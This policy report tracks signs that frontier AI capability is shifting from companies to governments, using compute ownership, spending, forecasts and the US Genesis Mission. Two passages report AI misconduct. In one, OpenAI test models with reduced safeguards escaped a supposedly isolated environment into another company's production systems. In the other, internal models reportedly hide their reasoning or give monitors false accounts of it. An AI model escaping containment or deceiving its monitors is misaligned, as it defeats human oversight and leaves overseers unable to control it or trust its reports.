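# Signs that frontier AI capability is moving from companies to governments

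## What counts as a shift from companies to governments

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Since 2024, almost all frontier models have come from private companies known as frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others, in China. Governments buy the labs' products and set some of the rules the labs work under, but so far they have not made the leading models themselves.

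That is an odd arrangement for a technology with plain military uses. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets it against nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, in all of which the state took a far larger part. Some writers doubt that it can last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call it the "Light-Touch" world and have seen no credible account of how it could stay stable. (Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to agree on a halt to frontier development, so it is hardly neutral on the point.)

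Nationalization, the usual word for this shift, is too imprecise to be much help. A government might buy a lab's model for its intelligence agencies, forbid the lab to sell it abroad, take a tenth of the shares, or hire the staff and build the next model itself. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a long range of measures, from steps such as licences for computing power to outright seizure. Only a few of those measures would leave a government able to make frontier AI, and which ones would do so depends on what making it requires.

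### What it takes to make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Developers train the network by running a vast quantity of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the weights whenever it gets something wrong.

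The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean the data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a base model with broad knowledge that still needs refining. In post-training, they refine it with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage takes less computing power but much more labour. Finally, they add software, such as a chat window, filters and web search tools, and deploy the model. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model, even without the company's permission.

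A government that wanted to do all this for itself would need four ingredients: compute, weights, staff with know-how, and money.

*Compute* means the chips and the data centers and electricity needed to run them. Labs use it to train models and again whenever someone uses one, and each use has taken more compute since models began writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some labs train on their own chips and others rent from cloud companies, so a government seeking control of a lab's compute might find that another company owns it.

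*Weights* are the finished product, and they are easy to copy. But a government that had only the weights of this year's best model would fall behind as the labs developed better models.

How quickly it fell behind would depend on what its staff knew. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models it never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took roughly 23 and 12 percent of this spending, respectively. On this evidence, a lab's main asset is its knowledge of what works, which is expensive to acquire, and much of that knowledge can leave with the staff.

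A latecomer can acquire some of this knowledge with less work by reading papers, hearing rumours, or training a model on the answers of a better one, which is known as distillation. If so, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question. A state that relied on copying would stay behind the leader because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, distillation requires a stronger model to copy from and so cannot by itself advance the state of the art.

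*Money* buys the other three, in amounts that few governments have ever budgeted for software. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. An earlier study by Epoch AI, the research group whose data Poleg charts, put hardware at 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. These figures are for a single model, but staying at the frontier also means building the next model while serving customers with the latest one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for compute in the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public.

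### Four things a state can gain

A state can gain *use* of a model, meaning its officials can run it. It can gain *release control*, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a lab offers the model. It can gain *ownership* of part or all of the company. Or it can gain *capability*, the power to train, improve and run frontier models without the labs.

Suppose a lab finishes a new model. If the army subscribes, it can use the model on the company's terms but has no say over who else subscribes. If a regulator can hold back the launch, the state controls the release, even if no official ever uses the model. If the treasury buys non-voting shares, the state owns part of the company but has no say in its decisions. If the state leaves the lab alone and trains an equally good model in its own data center, it has the capability itself, but the lab can still sell to anyone it likes.

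The non-voting shares have a real counterpart. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock without votes, a single founders' share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits, and a trust that will elect a majority of the board. A government could buy a large part of Anthropic and have no control over it. Full ownership would bring the right to give orders, but it would not guarantee capability. The Cairo Review argues that in China, where the state has far more leverage over private firms than Washington does, a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind, however much state computing it had.

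The distinction between having AI capability and having other powers over AI matters because a government that can only command or delay AI development, or buy the results, depends on others to keep building. If the labs stop, fail or leave the country, the government has very little left to use those powers on.

### The signposts

A signpost is an observable event or measure that would show capability or control passing from companies to a state. The table lists eight worth watching, each with the kind of event that would count as a shift and a similar event that would not.

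| Signpost | Movement | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State-directed training runs | A government sets the aims of a frontier-scale run and its own staff or contractors carry it out | An agency adapts a company's finished model, or trains a small scientific one |
| State-held data centers | A government owns or commands enough chips for a frontier run | A public supercomputer runs far below that scale, or a company leases public land |
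| Requisitioned compute | A government makes a company surrender chips or put state work first | A government rents cloud time at the market price |
| Control of weights | A government holds a copy it can run, or can forbid the lab to move or share its own | A security agency advises a lab on keeping thieves out |
| Approval of releases | A lab has to wait for an official's yes | A lab shows officials its test results and launches on the day it had planned |
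| Clearance rules for staff | The state decides who may work on frontier training | A few employees hold clearances for one defense contract |
| Public ownership | The state acquires votes, board seats or a veto | A public pension fund holds ordinary shares |
| Collapse of private funding | Labs cannot finance their next models and turn to public money | Share prices fall, or one weak company fails |

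Whether a training run or data center counts as a shift depends mostly on its size. The usual measure is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report. A state computer that would need years to perform that many operations is not evidence of a shift, even if it does excellent science. The largest runs also keep growing, so state computing can grow quickly and still fall further behind.

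Requisitioning chips is different from taking control of researchers, who can resign. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president prioritize defense orders and direct the use of private resources. She thinks that, read literally, the law might let the government take up so much computing power that no private lab could carry out a frontier training run. The companies would remain private, but their frontier work would end. Whether this would work in practice is disputed, especially without the agreement of Congress and the courts. A government could instead leave the leading labs' chips alone and get compute elsewhere, since Epoch AI has found that much of the world's AI compute is not used by those labs.

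Security is the most common source of confusion over weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by RAND, an American policy research organisation, which found that labs may be unable to keep determined states from stealing weights unless their own government helps. So officials, including those from intelligence agencies, may well be at a lab only to protect its weights, and their presence alone does not mean the government has acquired the model.

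The size of a shareholding can be a poor guide to the control it gives. A large stake may carry no votes, as at Anthropic, while a golden share (a special share with a veto over major decisions) may cost a government very little and give it more say than a quarter of the ordinary stock.

Collapse of private funding differs from the other seven because it can happen without government action. It belongs on the list because frontier development is too expensive to continue without a major funder. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls for the government to take over the companies in that case. But if investors left and no state stepped in, frontier development would slow down or stop, and nothing would have passed from companies to governments.

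### A six-step scale

This report uses the scale below to compare signposts across countries and years. The scale is original to this report, and no government or research group uses it.

- **0**: nothing has happened.
- **1**: somebody with the power to act proposes or threatens it.
- **2**: companies do it because the government asked.
- **3**: the government orders it in a single case.
- **4**: a standing rule requires it of everyone the rule covers.
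- **5**: the state does it, or owns it, itself.

The essay by Schneier and Sanders scores 0 because they are private citizens writing in a newspaper. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" scores 1. The Cairo Review interprets the bill as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems about right.

The scale grades steps by their legal form, which is often a poor guide to how much force they carry. The problem is worst at step 2, because a company that needs government contracts, power connections and export licences may not feel free to refuse a request. The executive order of June 2026 asked labs for early access to their models and allowed them to refuse, but according to the same article, several executives now believe that the government expects them to agree. A step 2 request of that kind may have as much force as a step 4 measure. Step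 3, on the other hand, may last only weeks, since whoever gave a single order can withdraw it. Washington's restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the same month was temporary.

The scores also don't reflect how much was at stake, so each one needs a note on that. For example, a small state computer scores 5, and a binding duty to fill in a form scores higher than a one-off order to hand over model weights. Governments don't order the collapse of private funding, so in that case the steps can grade only the government's response, from talk of a rescue to buying the company.

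At the start of 2024 the American readings were close to the bottom. The labs had made voluntary commitments to the White House the year before. The strongest measure in force was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the results of their safety tests and their large computing clusters. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. It did not require labs to get permission or run any particular test. If the largest runs passed 10^26 FLOP only in 2025, the order's threshold was probably above every model then in existence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so even a reading of 4 can return to 0. China started from what the Cairo Review calls "a stronger supervisory baseline", and its officials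 could pressure companies in many informal ways, but there too the leading developers were mostly private or partly private firms.

### Two forecasts from 2024

The bolder of two well-known forecasts comes from *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In part IV, *The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. He expected the leading labs to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

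He argues first that no private company could protect its model weights once China made stealing them its spies' top priority. In his view, only the state could vet and watch the staff closely enough and protect the data centers. He thinks this alone is nearly enough to force a government project. He adds that no chief executive should have sole command of what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that competing labs would struggle to slow down together when a safety problem appeared. But he presents all this mainly as a prediction and leaves open whether the project would be any good.

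Aschenbrenner imagines the government working with AI labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government that the labs would "voluntarily" agree to join. The quotation marks are his, apparently because the labs might have little choice, which is the problem with step 2. His proposal is looser than the one described in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts against events, which says he called for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

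He relies on two precedents, the Manhattan Project and the American response to Covid. In both, the government started slowly and then moved very fast. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full effort began only in December 1941. If a government takeover of AI followed this pattern, low readings at the end of 2026 would be only weak evidence against it, but low readings at the end of 2028 would refute it.

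Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, replied later in 2024 that it was wrong to picture a single project. They argued that frontier AI was unlike anything the United States had nationalized. It had absorbed more than $1 trillion of private money and employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it sat inside companies worth over a trillion dollars each. A takeover would meet fierce resistance in the courts and in Congress, and might lose the country its lead by removing the competition that had produced it. Washington could meet its security aims without one by adopting policy measures one at a time as worries grew, an approach Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalization. They keep total nationalization as a last resort.

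They list thirteen sets of levers, each running from mild to severe. Oversight could range from monitoring to resident officials like those the US nuclear regulator keeps at power plants, and limits on training could range from reporting to a ban. In one of their scenarios, set in 2029, news of Chinese autonomous weapons leads Washington to require clearances for key researchers, permits for advanced chips and government seats on the labs' boards, while the labs remain privately owned throughout.

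The weak point is that most of the obstacles they name are those of ordinary politics. A government that believed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was a year or two away might care much less about lawsuits and share prices. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly over how frightened Washington will become, and neither settles that question. The lever theory is also rather easy to confirm, because their list of levers includes ordinary government contracts, so almost any dealings between the state and a lab will fit.

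The Cairo Review, with two more years of events to draw on, is closer to Cheng and Katzke. It expects Washington to move from visibility to conditional permission and then to operational integration, and to consider seizure seriously only if those fail or a crisis intervenes. It also thinks improvised responses to particular disputes may extend government control more than legislation does. Mergers between labs, a shared secure site or an appropriation in the trillions would instead support Aschenbrenner's forecast, the only one of the two in which the government runs frontier development. Cheng and Katzke think the state will most likely gain control over the use and release of models, and possibly some ownership, but still depend on private labs to build them.

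## How far companies' lead has grown since 2024

In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, and companies owned less than 40 percent. By early 2025, companies owned about 80 percent, governments and universities owned about 15 percent, and joint projects owned the rest, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

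### Who owns the machines

Nobody keeps a full register of AI supercomputers, so Pilz and colleagues compiled their own dataset. They ran automated web searches covering 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts, and checked every candidate by hand. They added machines from the Top500 (a voluntary ranking of supercomputers) and from a list of notable AI models. The dataset includes about 500 machines that used AI chips, stood on a single campus and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's best system at the time.

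By their own estimate, those 500 make up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing. They caught about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's. A sample that thin would normally be a poor basis for estimating shares, but here the likely bias helps. Governments tend to advertise their supercomputers and companies often keep quiet, so the missing machines are probably more private than the ones in the sample. (Secret government machines are the obvious exception.)

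The performance of the best company supercomputers multiplied by 2.7 each year, compared with 1.9 for the best public ones. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles about every two years. In March 2025 the largest known public supercomputer, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus about $7 billion.

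Most of the period that Pilz and colleagues studied came before 2024. For 2024 and 2025, the best evidence is a count of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* These figures cover only five companies, so some of their gain may have come from other companies' share rather than from governments'.

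OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from the big cloud companies and own very little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts the computing power a company uses separately from what it owns, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI went from using 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. El Capitan has 22 percent of the computing power of a machine with 200,000 such chips, so it equals roughly 44,000 of them, or about a fortieth of what OpenAI was using.

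### What each side spends

Charles Fitzgerald, who follows the large technology companies' quarterly accounts, reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, which was up 84 percent from a year earlier and equal to 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024. His percentages imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024 and about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

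The federal spending figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress on agencies' spending on computing research. It includes only the parts of the Pentagon that report their spending.

| Year | Four companies' capital spending | Federal AI research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
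| 2024 | About $250 billion | $2.24 billion | About 110 to 1 |
| 2025 | About $450 billion, at the third quarter's pace | $2.36 billion | About 190 to 1 |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion expected | $1.83 billion requested | About 400 to 1 |

The 2025 company figure is crude because spending changed from quarter to quarter and federal fiscal years begin in October. The 2026 federal figure is the White House's request, which Congress can raise or cut. The same document gives a broader total of $2.8 billion for AI research in 2026, which presumably includes AI work that agencies file under other headings. Using that total, the 2026 ratio is about 260 to 1.

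A larger problem with these ratios is that they compare buildings and chips with research grants. Much of the companies' hardware serves paying customers, and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and the rest of the company includes many warehouses. A fairer comparison uses the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI alone spent on research computing in 2024, which is still more than twice that year's federal AI research budget. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal nondefense AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts, but the companies are far ahead by all of these measures.

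The four companies also expect to spend about four times the 2026 request for federal research and development in all fields, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $181.4 billion. With SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the companies' total could reach $828 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that this is approaching the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defense.

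The American government has the money for a frontier AI project but has so far chosen to spend it on other things. In April 2026 the White House proposed raising defense spending by $445 billion in a single year, which would cover more than half of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026. The same proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to Buntz (2026) in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. Scientific American reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) that a separate $5 billion pledge for AI in science will draw on the budgets of existing agencies such as NASA.

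Whether the companies can keep spending this much is less certain. Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald still thinks the four companies he follows will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

Few countries besides the United States and China could train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that these two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They think other countries can realistically hope to run models on their own soil and govern how people use them.

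### Models that nobody outside can buy

Industry now makes over 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Its share was already high well before 2024. Pilz and colleagues cite earlier research in which universities' share of large-scale models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023. Because the public sector's share was already so small, it is a poor measure of how much companies' lead has grown in the last two years. More recently, according to the AI Index, developers have increasingly withheld training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, and the most capable systems are the least transparent.

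Some of the most capable systems are not on sale. Anthropic disclosed one in August 2026, under the name "Model 2". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company's staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself) and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company called this routine, since it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to sell. It also said Model 2 was a smaller improvement than the one it had seen earlier in the year.

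By November the gap had widened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Her sources are anonymous, but there is already public evidence of the models' strength. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

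A government that buys its AI from these labs therefore gets weaker models than the labs' own engineers use. The gap may also widen, because the labs use the stronger models to write code and produce data, which is much of the work of building the next model.

The gap in knowledge is perhaps more serious. Once a model is on sale, any agency with a subscription can test it. Unless officials have a right of access to an unreleased model, they have to rely on what the company reports and what worried employees tell journalists. Labs have always held finished models for a while before launch, but outsiders could eventually test them. If a lab never plans to release a model, outsiders may never get that chance, and a review that is triggered by preparations for release may never happen.

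An accident in July 2026 showed why officials might want to know how labs use their models internally. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that it believed was isolated. The models got out and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that regulators had focused on the terms on which labs release models to the public, while this failure lay in how a lab deployed them. Even the labs may not know everything about their own systems, because the most advanced internal models, according to Mills's sources, sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

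Pilz and colleagues warned in 2025 that governments were losing track of how much AI infrastructure their own countries contained. They suggested requiring companies to report the performance of their largest machines and how much computing power they have. Those reports would help governments track chips, but someone would still have to test an unreleased model to find out what it can do.

### Does owning more mean having more power?

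Segal's essay makes the broadest argument from this kind of evidence. Like Hastings-Woodhouse, he contrasts AI with earlier technologies that the state drove, and he calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest engines of AI innovation today. He adds that these companies understand the technology better than their regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. He thinks the companies could set technical standards before regulators do, or cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content. He concludes that the United States lacks the predictable balance of power it needs between the companies and the state.

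His main example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply chain risk while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. The dispute is a good example of imbalance, but it doesn't show that companies have the upper hand, because the Pentagon could punish Anthropic even while depending on its product. The export order of June 2026 fits even less well with the idea that companies rival states. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

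A government with very little frontier compute took two frontier models off the market at short notice. The ownership and spending figures are good evidence of who can build frontier AI, but much weaker evidence of who has authority over it. Segal's comparison of companies with countries seems right for a small state that rents its AI from abroad, but much less so for the US government. He advises the government to build strong relations with the companies and avoid overreach, which could slow innovation and make allies distrust American technology. Following this advice would leave the capability with the companies.

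### Could there be a secret government system?

All of this evidence is public, so it may miss computers owned by intelligence agencies, which do not publish lists of them. The National Science and Technology Council's supplement names the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence among the participating agencies, but its budget tables have no line for either. The federal figures above therefore probably leave out some of the most relevant spending.

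Counting chips solves part of the problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from what sellers report, then works out who bought the chips. Chips that a government secretly bought from Nvidia in large numbers should still be in the world total, most likely among those assigned to "Other" customers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that this total passed 15 million in January 2026. The five big companies hold 71 percent, which leaves a little over 4 million for everyone else. It is very unlikely that a secret state fleet as large as OpenAI's existed at the end of 2025. It would take up about two-fifths of that remainder, and the rest would have to cover SpaceX, the smaller cloud companies and all of China. It would also draw about 1.9 gigawatts, as much as 1.5 million American homes, which would be hard to hide from a power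 company.

A smaller secret fleet of 100,000 H100s would be less than 1 percent of the world total, and Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for OpenAI alone is about nine times as wide as that. Such a fleet would have half the chips of Colossus, so its peak speed would be about 10^20 operations a second. At 40 percent of its peak, the rate that Pilz and colleagues assume, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, roughly the scale of the largest training runs in 2025. The public record cannot exclude a secret run of that size. Such a run is unlikely to have produced a rival to the best models, however, because a secret project would also need its own years of experiments and the researchers to carry them out.

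The chip count would miss some ways a government could get computing power. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so an agency could use a great deal of Amazon's or Microsoft's hardware without being counted as an owner. The estimates exclude chips smuggled into China, and the Chinese total covers chips sold to companies there without showing how many the state controls. The count might also miss chips designed for a government, although a single manufacturer in Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, so they exclude anything a government bought in 2026.

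### Which signposts have moved

Of all the signposts, state-held data centers show the clearest shift away from governments. Governments do own AI machines, which would score 5 on the six-step scale, but their share of the total has fallen sharply. State-directed training runs suggest the same shift, though less certainly, because a training run is easier to hide than a fleet of machines.

The power to approve releases is becoming less useful to governments that have it, because a lab can keep using its best model internally without releasing it. But if five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, the US government would have only a few firms to deal with in any attempt to requisition it. The companies' capital spending now exceeds the cash they generate, so they depend more on lenders and investors than they did a year ago, though private funding has not collapsed. This evidence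 is of little use for judging changes in staff clearances, legal control of weights or public shareholdings, which can give a government more control without it owning any chips.

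## The Genesis Mission and government-owned computing

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

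The Commission, an official body, recommended a government project five months after Aschenbrenner predicted one. But its version would have paid companies to do the work, so most of the know-how would have stayed with them. The Commission can only advise, so its recommendation scores 0 on the six-step scale. Congress has not set up the program.

A year later, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 November, repeated the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The order binds federal agencies, which the Commission had no power to do, but its goal is much more modest.

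### What the order requires

The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories, must set up an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, federal scientific data, robotic laboratories, and AI agents that plan and run experiments. The platform is also to include "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models that researchers train on data from one field, such as materials or fusion, and then adapt to many tasks within it.

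The order does not mention AGI. It concerns the use of AI in research, and a model that predicts how an alloy will crack lacks the general capabilities of Claude or GPT. But the order requires the platform's computers to be "capable of supporting large-scale model training", and chips that can train a large chemistry model can also train a general one. The computers are therefore a better guide to what the government could do than the mission's stated purpose.

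The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to find out what computing it could use, 120 to plan how to bring in data, and 240 to review the country's robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, it had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. None of these tasks requires a model of any particular size.

The order names no companies, but it requires the department to draw up standard agreements with firms that have advanced AI, data or computing. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026 it set up a consortium, but reports of its size differ. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) gives more than 340 members in July, including 157 companies. *1 year into Genesis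 Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives about 40 participating organisations for the same month and about 70 by November. Perhaps the larger number includes everyone who signed up and the smaller only those who contribute.

Industry partners have promised $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, as computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge). Microsoft's share is $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud and AI credit over three years and the rest is engineering help. These contributions let government scientists use frontier models but do not help them build one.

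### Money and results

The order provided no money, and its main instructions apply only as far as Congress funds them. The $5 billion pledge of July 2026 draws on agencies' existing budgets. For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers of Congress refused, according to Wilkinson, and a Senate committee's draft would cap Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. That cap is less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. In early December Congress had not settled the department's 2027 funding, and the department was running on the previous year's funding under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

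Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he also disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis. If the reports are right, the mission is growing by taking money from the science it is supposed to speed up.

The first year's results are mostly research grants. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion from partners and one new supercomputer. A call for proposals in March offered $293 million and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. If that sum paid for all 297 projects, they would average about $1 million each. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, will simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day. Another will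 apply AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants.

(The department now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. The new name is no evidence that it is working on the superintelligence of Aschenbrenner's forecast.)

### The laboratories' machines

The one new machine is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs it for the Energy Department, Lux has a little over 4,000 AMD chips in about 500 servers. AMD is paying part of the cost. In exchange, half of the machine's 3.5 million server-hours a year are set aside for paying users, public or private, and the rest go to the Genesis Mission. AMD will use some of the paid hours to develop and test its own products and can bring in partners to use others. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on large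 machines, understands that AMD buys its time at roughly cost. The Genesis Mission, the government's flagship AI program, therefore has the use of about 2,000 of Lux's chips on average.

Lux was also late. The Department of Energy promised it for early 2026 in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), but AMD later said it expected funded projects to start in October 2026. In November, Lux entered the Top500 ranking in 14th place.

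Oak Ridge's second machine, Discovery, will use AMD chips and is due in 2028. The department is buying it from the manufacturer HPE through an ordinary purchase, which makes it a clearer case of a state-owned computer than Lux. The department puts the combined public and private investment in the two machines at more than $1 billion. The NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, plans two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

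The largest plans are for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) announces two computers there, Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, planned for 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000, planned for later. Researchers would use both to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science", which is the closest the department has come to announcing a frontier project. By comparison, the two new AI machines in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *New Systems* have 64 chips each.

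Accounts differ on how far Argonne's Equinox and Solstice machines have progressed. *Energy Secretary and NVIDIA Exec Detail 'Genesis Mission'*, which began as an Nvidia blog post, describes Equinox as "already coming online" and lists 100,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips for Solstice. An undated Argonne National Laboratory page describes both machines as "in the planning stages", and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission*, also undated, describes them as in early development. The department's anniversary fact sheet lists only Lux as deployed. Equinox was therefore probably not in service by late November 2026, even if some equipment had arrived.

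It is still unclear who will pay for Solstice. The department mentions only shared investment and shared computing power. Lockwood could not establish who was paying, where Solstice would be built or exactly what it was for, though Argonne has since said that it will be on Argonne's campus. At the price per chip that xAI paid for Colossus, Solstice would cost $3.5 billion, more than seven times the Senate's ceiling for the whole mission, and newer chips usually cost more. Unless Congress provides far more money, the companies will have to pay for most of it, and they will presumably want a good deal of the computing time in return.

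### Private data centers on federal land

The government also lets companies build their own data centers on federal land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find sites. President Trump replaced that order with his own in July 2025, and the same month the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge reservation, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Under these plans, private developers finance, build and run the data centers. The government collects rent and can attach conditions to the lease, but owning the land does not give it the right to run its own models there.

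A private AI data center could be built a short drive from Lux on the same federal reservation at Oak Ridge, but only Lux would count as government-owned computing.

Solstice could be either kind. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* left open whether Oracle would manage the Argonne machines, as it does with cloud equipment it installs on customers' premises. Lockwood thinks Equinox will follow that model. If Oracle owns and runs Solstice and sells half of its computing time to companies, the machine will be more like a private data center on leased land than like Discovery, even though it stands inside a national laboratory.

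### How long would a frontier run take?

A simple formula gives the time a training run needs on a given machine:

time = C / (N × p × u)

C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilisation, the share of peak speed the run achieves. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

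Solstice would need about 129 days to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. It would have 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole machine would perform about 9 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

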